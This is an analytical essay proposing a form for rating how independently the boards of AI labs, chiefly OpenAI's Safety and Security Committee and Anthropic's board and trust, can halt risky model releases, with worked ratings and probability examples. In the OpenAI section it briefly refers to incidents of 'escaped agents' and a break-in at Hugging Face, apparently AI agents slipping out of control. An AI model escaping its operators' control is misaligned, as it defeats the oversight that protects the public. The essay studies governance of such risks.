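Most critics worry that bodies such as the LTBT and the OpenAI Foundation will do too little. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept this concern but warn that these bodies may also do too much. They call the members "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a public purpose. Guardians don't answer to investors and have no money at stake, so little stops them from making a decision that harms both the company and its mission.

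The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that independent directors would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and could override Unilever on that subject. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories where the directors had wanted to stop sales.

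Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake and then had to back down. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter describe as among the more safety-oriented researchers, later left to start competing companies. The directors' decision, which they made partly for safety reasons, may therefore have made OpenAI less safe.

They argue that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk, since the Foundation still appoints the company's directors and its committee can block decisions on safety. They prefer Anthropic's design because investors could end the trust, and they expected this "kill switch" to discourage trustees from going too far. Their argument concerns the structure before the IPO, and the switch may reassure outside investors less if the co-founders must now agree to its use.

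The evidence for the warning is thin. By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have had guardians who could override investors, and the two failures happened at two of them. Unilever's troubles also had other causes. Its chief executive was already under pressure over a failed £50 billion bid for a healthcare business when he announced his departure. Murati and Sutskever left OpenAI months after its crisis, and by then may have had other reasons to go.

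*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, made the case for guardians before Fried and Reiter wrote. It explains that Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a group of experts to elect most of the board. On that view, a loss to investors doesn't prove that guardians have failed. If a delay costs investors $10 billion but cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by two percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $20 billion. Investors might still vote against the delay, because most of the victims of a disaster would be other people.

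Defenders of guardians could also see the two failures as a reason to strengthen guardians, or at least to make them line up support before they act. Both boards made dramatic decisions that they lacked the power to sustain. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever could sell the rights they were trying to protect, and OpenAI's lost because the staff could move to Microsoft. A kill switch would have discouraged both boards, but it would also discourage a board with good evidence that a model was dangerous.

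Fried and Reiter's warning is most useful as a reason to prefer small powers that directors can use early. If a committee holds back one model for a month and turns out to be wrong, it can correct the mistake by releasing the model. Directors whose only effective power is to dismiss the chief executive will either hesitate until it is too late or risk another crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. OpenAI's SSC has the smaller kind of power in writing. Anthropic's directors can order a delay by majority vote, but an assessor should ask whether they have ever done so, and whether the company has a procedure for doing it without starting a fight over who runs Anthropic.

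## Combining the checks: a worked assessment of OpenAI and Anthropic

The checks can give conflicting results. A committee may have a legal veto and two specialists but no staff, or a board may be independent of the chief executive but know little about AI. An assessor therefore needs a consistent way to record the results and draw a conclusion from them.

The form below is a proposal based on research about ordinary companies and banks, and nobody has tested it at an AI lab. The first table lists the question for each criterion, the evidence to request and the strength of the research.

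| Criterion | Question | Evidence to request | Strength of the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded challenge | Has the group made management give up something it wanted? | Management's first recommendation, the final decision, minutes | Moderate: large samples of votes, but none about safety |
| Financial ties | How much would each director lose from a delay? | Shares, outside businesses, contracts, total wealth | Moderate: pay affects conduct, but the evidence from the financial crisis has several explanations |
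| Personal ties and selection | Who chose each director, and how close is the director to management? | Search records, work history, questionnaire on friendships | Fairly strong: studies of directors' deaths and of forced board changes |
| Tenure and renewal | Who decides whether each director stays, and when? | Bylaws, term dates, what happened to past dissenters | Moderate: careful studies of Chinese votes, with conflicting results on later careers |
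| Expertise | Can the directors find the weak point in a risk report? | Careers, and a test on an old report | Mixed: experts supervised better in some studies and favoured risk in others |
| Information and time | Does the evidence arrive early enough to use? | Dates of incidents and briefings, page counts, staff list | Fairly strong: studies of forced board changes, mergers and deaths |
| Power | Can the group halt a decision and make the halt last? | Charter, bylaws, contracts, override clauses | Weak: legal analysis and a handful of cases |

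Weak research on a criterion is no reason to skip it. Researchers have little evidence about board power because few boards have fought their managers in public, but a committee that can only give advice can't stop a release by itself.

The second table defines the ratings. The assessor should rate each director separately on financial ties, personal ties and renewal, because one director's clean record doesn't remove another's conflict. The other four ratings apply to the whole group.

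| Criterion | Good | Doubtful | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded challenge | Documents confirm that management made a costly concession | Requests or delays whose cost to management is unclear | Many hard decisions and no objection |
| Financial ties | Would lose under 1% of wealth in a moderate fall | Close to 1%, or runs a company that buys the lab's products | Would lose well over 1% |
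| Personal ties and selection | People independent of management chose the director | Former colleague, or management influenced the choice | Manager, close friend of the chief executive, or management's own choice |
| Tenure and renewal | People outside the dispute decide | Colleagues who took part in the dispute decide | The chief executive or close allies decide |
| Expertise | At least two outside directors can dispute technical evidence | One can | None can |
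| Information and time | The group has its own staff and hears of incidents within days | Management writes everything the directors read | Directors learn of incidents from the news |
| Power | Releases need the group's approval, and outsiders must agree to any change | The group can halt a release, but others could repeal the power or override it | The group can only advise |

The assessor should enter "doubtful" when the evidence is mixed and "unknown" when it is missing. They should also mark the basis for each entry as "documented" if a public source or a lab's records state the fact, or "inferred" if they worked it out from other facts.

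### Why a total score misleads

Many ratings are weighted averages of scores on separate criteria. Suppose an assessor scores two hypothetical boards from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The first board's directors are outsiders with little money at stake. The second board's directors are experts, and most of them own a lot of the lab's stock.

| Criterion | Outsider board | Expert board |
| --- | --- | --- |
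| Recorded challenge | 6 | 6 |
| Financial ties | 9 | 1 |
| Personal ties and selection | 8 | 5 |
| Tenure and renewal | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 3 | 10 |
| Information and time | 4 | 9 |
| Power | 6 | 6 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **6.1** | **6.3** |
| **Average with financial ties counted twice** | **6.5** | **5.6** |

The expert board scores higher with equal weights, but the outsider board scores higher by a comfortable margin if financial ties count twice. No study shows which weights are right for a lab, so whoever sets them can decide the ranking.

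An average also lets expertise offset a conflict of interest. The expert board trails by eight points on financial ties but gains seven of them back on expertise. Yet a director who would lose a lot of money from a delay may understand the danger well and still approve the release.

Multiplying a board's scores reflects how oversight works better than averaging them, because a board must notice a danger, be willing to object and have the power to stop the release. Suppose the outsider board has a 50% chance of noticing a danger, an 80% chance of being willing to object and an 80% chance of succeeding. Its overall chance of stopping a dangerous release is 32%. If the expert board's chances are 90%, 10% and 80%, its overall chance is only about 7%. Giving the outsider board enough staff to notice 90% of dangers would raise its overall chance to about 58%.

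Nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to publish their product as a score. The steps also affect one another, since directors who are willing to object probably look harder for problems. But multiplying the probabilities shows why one very bad result can make the others almost irrelevant.

Another method is to set conditions that a board must meet whatever its other results. This prevents strengths from hiding a fatal weakness, but it makes small differences look large. If the limit is 1% of a director's wealth, a director at 0.9% passes and one at 1.1% fails. If an assessor sets many conditions, every lab may fail, and the assessment won't show which board is better.

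A profile avoids both problems by listing the seven results without a total. But it doesn't give readers the verdict they want, and labs and their critics can quote only the results that suit them.

The best choice is a profile with three minimum conditions and no total:

- Enough directors to control the decision have no material financial or personal conflict.
- The group can halt the decision, and the managers it oversees can't remove that power on their own.
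- The group receives the main safety evidence before it decides.

These conditions correspond to the willingness, power and knowledge that a board needs to stop a release, so a board that fails any one of them should fail overall. A record of challenges isn't a condition, because a good board may have had little to object to. If the evidence is missing, the verdict should be "not shown", so that a secretive lab doesn't pass but its secrecy isn't treated as proof of a conflict.

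The choice of three conditions is debatable. Someone who thinks expertise is essential could add it as a fourth. If a different list would change the verdict, the assessor should say so.

### Counting the directors who take the decision

The assessor should apply the form to the group that takes the safety decision, because an average for the full board can be misleading. If all five members of a safety committee have conflicts and the other six directors have none, 55% of the board is still free of conflicts.

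The number of unconflicted directors needed depends on the voting rule. The table assumes that every director votes, a simple majority decides and nobody has a tie-breaking vote.

| Directors voting | Needed to order a halt | Needed to withhold approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |

If only a bare majority of a committee's directors are unconflicted, one director's mistake can let a dangerous release through. Suppose each unconflicted director objects to such a release 80% of the time, and conflicted directors never do. A five-member committee with three unconflicted directors would stop the release only if all three objected, which would happen 51% of the time (0.8³). With four unconflicted directors, the chance of stopping it rises to 82%, and with five, to 94%. The real figures would differ because directors influence one another, but a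 committee of five should aim for at least four unconflicted directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the right group to assess for OpenAI's releases. It appears to have five members. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed in September 2026 that Zico Kolter chaired the committee and that Paul Christiano was joining. Fortune (2025) reported the previous November that the other three members also sat on OpenAI's board, and named Paul Nakasone as one of them. The remaining two are probably Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, who also sat on the board and were on the committee in September 2024.

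The committee is more independent than it used to be. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported in September that Altman was leaving and that the committee would be able to delay launches.

| Criterion | Rating | Evidence | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded challenge | Doubtful | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay, but not to what management wanted | Documented |
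| Financial ties | Doubtful for D'Angelo, unknown for four | D'Angelo runs a customer of OpenAI; current shareholdings aren't public | Documented for D'Angelo |
| Personal ties and selection | Good for D'Angelo and Seligman, doubtful for Christiano, unknown for two | D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, a board without Altman chose Seligman, and Christiano used to work at OpenAI | Inferred |
| Tenure and renewal | Doubtful for all five | The Foundation's board can probably remove them, and most of its members also sit on the company's board | Inferred |
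| Expertise | Good | Kolter and Christiano can dispute each other's reading of technical evidence | Documented |
| Information and time | Unknown | No public record of dedicated staff, or of when the committee first heard about the escaped agents | Unknown |
| Power | Doubtful | The committee can halt releases, but the Foundation's board could probably rewrite its authority | Documented for the power, inferred for the weakness |

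The average member has served on the committee for about two years, so its members are still fairly new to a fast-changing subject. The committee needs three of its five members to be free of conflicts to have an unconflicted majority. D'Angelo is the only one with a tie on the advocacy groups' list, so there could be four unconflicted members. But if Kolter still has a valuable stake in the testing company Gray Swan, and Christiano still has equity from his former job at OpenAI, only Nakasone and Seligman would remain. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by disclosing whether Kolter and Christiano still have these holdings.

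In the best case, those answers are reassuring and the requests for delay slowed OpenAI when management did not want to slow down. The committee then has four members without conflicts of interest, two of whom understand the technical evidence, and a veto that management respects. Christiano wrote on joining that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the risk. He had reason to be polite about new colleagues, but he was willing to criticise OpenAI in the same statement.

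In the worst case, the delays were convenient for management, and the committee heard about the escaped agents only after the break-in at Hugging Face. The committee may also have less authority than the agreement with California suggests. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the committee's contractual right of approval, including whether it still exists. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

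Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony in the Musk trial that supports the pessimistic reading. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so his answer doesn't prove that the nonprofit neglects oversight, but it is a surprising description of an organisation whose committee can block the company's releases.

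An assessor should also find out what the committee did in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force. For example, the older policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models released to outsiders. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new policy. If the committee discussed that gap and asked for changes, the drafts will be much better evidence than a delay of a few days.

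Kolter's testimony makes the best case more plausible for ordinary releases, but the incidents of summer 2026 make the worst case more plausible for models still in training or testing. Sizov reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. His silence shows little, because a committee chair may have good legal reasons for it.

### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's directors don't decide ordinary releases, so the form describes how the board might act if it had to approve an exceptional risk report or stepped in to order a delay.

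The most recent full list of directors is by loops and dates from 7 October 2026. It has six names and a vacancy, and an assessor should check it against Anthropic's latest filing.

| Criterion | Rating | Evidence | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded challenge | Unknown | No public case of directors delaying a release or attaching a condition to one | Unknown |
| Financial ties | Bad for Dario and Daniela Amodei, doubtful for Yasmin Razavi, unknown for three | The founders probably have most of their wealth in Anthropic, and Razavi's firm invested in it; the other three directors' total wealth isn't public | Inferred for the founders, documented for Razavi's firm |
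| Personal ties and selection | Good for four, bad for the Amodeis | The trust chose Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and probably Chris Liddell, and investors chose Razavi; the Amodeis are managers | Documented, except for Liddell |
| Tenure and renewal | Good for three, bad for Razavi and the Amodeis | The trust decides who keeps its seats, and the co-founders' company decides the rest | Documented |
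| Expertise | Bad among outside directors | None has a public career in AI safety research, though Narasimhan knows drug safety | Inferred |
| Information and time | Unknown | A safety and risk committee exists, but what it receives, and when, isn't public | Unknown |
| Power | Doubtful | The board can order a delay, but the co-founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust | Documented for the power, inferred for the override |

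With all seven seats filled, four directors could order a delay. If only the trust's four directors were unconflicted, they would all have to agree. At the 80% rate used above, all four would object 41% of the time. If Razavi were equally willing to object, the chance that at least four of the five would do so would rise to 74%. Razavi's financial position may therefore matter more than anyone else's, even though the trust controls a majority of the seats.

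With one seat still empty, the chief executive could decide a three-to-three vote. The assessor should check whether he kept his tie-breaking power after the IPO, and whether a major release counts as a conflict of interest that would stop him from using it. For an exceptional risk report, the trustees can also withhold their own approval without winning a board vote.

In the best case, the trust has filled its vacant seat, and all four of its directors have little at stake financially and were chosen by trustees who hold no shares. Anthropic could also afford to delay a release. It had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, according to Mowshowitz, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the IPO raised $81.3 billion. New investors would find it hard to force a release by threatening to withhold money, though Anthropic's commitments to buy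 computing capacity are much larger than its cash.

In the worst case, the directors have never changed a safety decision and learn of most such decisions only after they are made. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. If so, directors who wanted a long pause would have to oppose the company's strategy as well as a release date. He also describes the trust as a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". If he is right, its directors may supervise accounts and executives very well but be slow to question a risk report.

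When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said the trust's role was to appoint directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its public mission. A director who balances the two in earnest could approve a risky release without neglecting any duty. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions.

No challenge by Anthropic's directors is on record, but that doesn't mean they are passive. According to Anthropic, Hastings has served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. An assessor could ask former colleagues how he behaved when he disagreed with a founder, and could examine the long careers of Narasimhan and Liddell in the same way.

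Both companies receive a verdict of "not shown" on the three minimum conditions. OpenAI is stronger on expertise and on bringing releases to directors. Anthropic is stronger on who chooses and keeps the directors, provided the trust fills its seats and nobody overrides it. Both could change the verdict by disclosing directors' financial exposure and when directors received safety evidence. Anthropic would also have to publish how an override works.

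### Existing ratings

Several organisations rate AI labs, but they pay little attention to how individual directors behave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked experts to grade seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* in summer 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. One of the six areas graded was governance and accountability, which covered company structure and whistleblowing policies.

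SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates labs' risk management and checks whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, gave labs credit for having an independent board able to oversee them. These are useful minimum tests, but a lab could pass them with a committee whose members had never asked a difficult question.

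Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI is more detailed. It goes through 20 commitments that OpenAI made to California, nearly all of which it also made to Delaware.

| Rating | Number of commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The coalition often wrote "presumed compliant" when it had found no sign of a breach, as with the annual training for directors who sit on both boards, for which it found no public confirmation. Presuming compliance is reasonable for a legal commitment, but an assessor of independence should write "unknown", because much of what matters happens in private. The review also measures whether OpenAI keeps its 20 promises, and a company could keep them all and still have directors who never object.

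As a listed company, Anthropic may also receive commercial governance ratings. Institutional Shareholder Services, for instance, scores companies on their boards, pay, shareholder rights, and oversight of audit and risk. Anthropic could score lower on a rating designed for shareholders because a trust without shares elects most of its board, although that arrangement may make it easier to delay for safety reasons.

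Commercial governance ratings have a poor record even on the subjects they were designed for. *Rating the Ratings* (Robert Daines, Ian Gow and David Larcker, 2010) tested whether several of them predicted events such as corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits and weak performance, and found that most predicted little or nothing. The raters had thousands of companies to learn from, so an untested form for a few AI labs deserves even less trust at first.

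### How a lab could game the form

A lab that knows the criteria can improve its ratings without making its directors more independent. Management might propose a launch date a week earlier than it actually intends, so that the committee can "delay" it. The lab could promise directors future shares instead of giving them shares now, or appoint a respected academic whose research group depends on the lab's grants.

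Clearer definitions stop some of these tricks. The assessor should count promised shares as owned, include payments to a director's employer, and give credit for a delay only if internal documents from before the dispute show the date management really wanted. But a lab can use any published definition to see where the limit is. An assessor can publish the criteria in advance and keep secret which past decisions it will examine until the review begins.

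Random selection makes it harder for a lab to manipulate which decisions the assessor reviews. Suppose a lab made ten important decisions and wants to hide two of them. If the assessor picks five at random, the chance of including at least one of those two is 78%. If the assessor picks seven, the chance rises to 93%. This works only if the list of decisions is complete, so the assessor should build one from release logs, incident reports and interviews with safety staff, and compare it with the list that management supplies.

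A committee might also have an excellent record because managers send it only easy cases. The assessor should therefore look for important safety decisions that never reached the committee, and rate its power lower if there are many.

### When assessors disagree

Two careful assessors may agree on the facts about a director but rate him differently because they disagree about what a criterion covers. One might rate Christiano's personal ties "doubtful" because he led a research team at OpenAI, while another rates them "good" because he has publicly criticised the company. Under the definitions above, being a former colleague counts as "doubtful", and Christiano's criticism belongs in the written explanation.

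Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records show how common this is. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters and found that the average correlation between their scores was only 0.54. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to measuring the same thing differently, 38% to covering different things and 6% to using different weights.

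Weights can still reverse the order of two boards with close scores, as in the invented example, and the result for ESG raters may not hold for a form with seven criteria. But agreeing on weights would leave most of the disagreement unresolved, so assessors will gain more by defining exactly what evidence each rating requires.

Two assessors should fill in the form separately before comparing answers. They can settle a factual disagreement by finding another document. If they disagree about a judgement, they should publish both ratings and their reasons. Averaging "good" and "bad" into "doubtful" would wrongly suggest that both assessors had found mixed evidence.

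Rotating assessors every few years would make them less likely to go easy on a lab in the hope of being invited back, though a new assessor would need time to learn how the lab works.

### Testing whether the form works

There are too few labs to test soon whether boards with good ratings object more often to dangerous releases. Suppose a highly rated board objects to 20% of difficult decisions and a poorly rated one to 5%. A researcher would need about 75 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If each board faced ten difficult decisions a year, that would take seven and a half years, and many of the directors would have left by then.

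Researchers could test parts of the form sooner outside AI, where there are more boards to study. Hospitals, banks and drug companies all make decisions in which profit conflicts with outsiders' safety. A researcher could rate several hundred of their boards and see which ones delayed a product, closed an unsafe service or changed a risky plan. Researchers could also use Chinese board voting records to test how well financial ties, selection and renewal together predict dissent. Neither test would prove that the form works at an AI lab, but there would be little reason to trust it at one if it failed in every other industry.

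Someone could also test the form on past failures by removing the names and outcomes from the records of boards such as HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank, mixing them with records from similar companies that avoided disaster, and asking assessors to rate them all. The comparison companies are essential because weaknesses look decisive once a company has collapsed, even though healthy companies may have had the same ones. OpenAI's 2023 crisis would be a poor test case because it has shaped so much thinking about AI governance, including the form's question about power, that a good match would be no surprise.

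Assessors can also make predictions about the labs. Before OpenAI's next disclosure about the SSC, for example, each assessor could write down the probability that it will describe a delay that management opposed. They could do the same before a director's reappointment or the trust's next board appointment. A few correct predictions would prove little, but repeated mistakes in the same direction would show that the form is biased. An assessor who repeatedly expects directors to object when they don't should rate boards more harshly.

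Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Labs could make that easier by publishing a short record of each major safety decision a year after making it. The record would state what management proposed, what the directors changed and how long any delay lasted, but could leave out security details and trade secrets. Ten labs reporting five decisions a year would produce 150 cases in three years, enough for a first test of the form.
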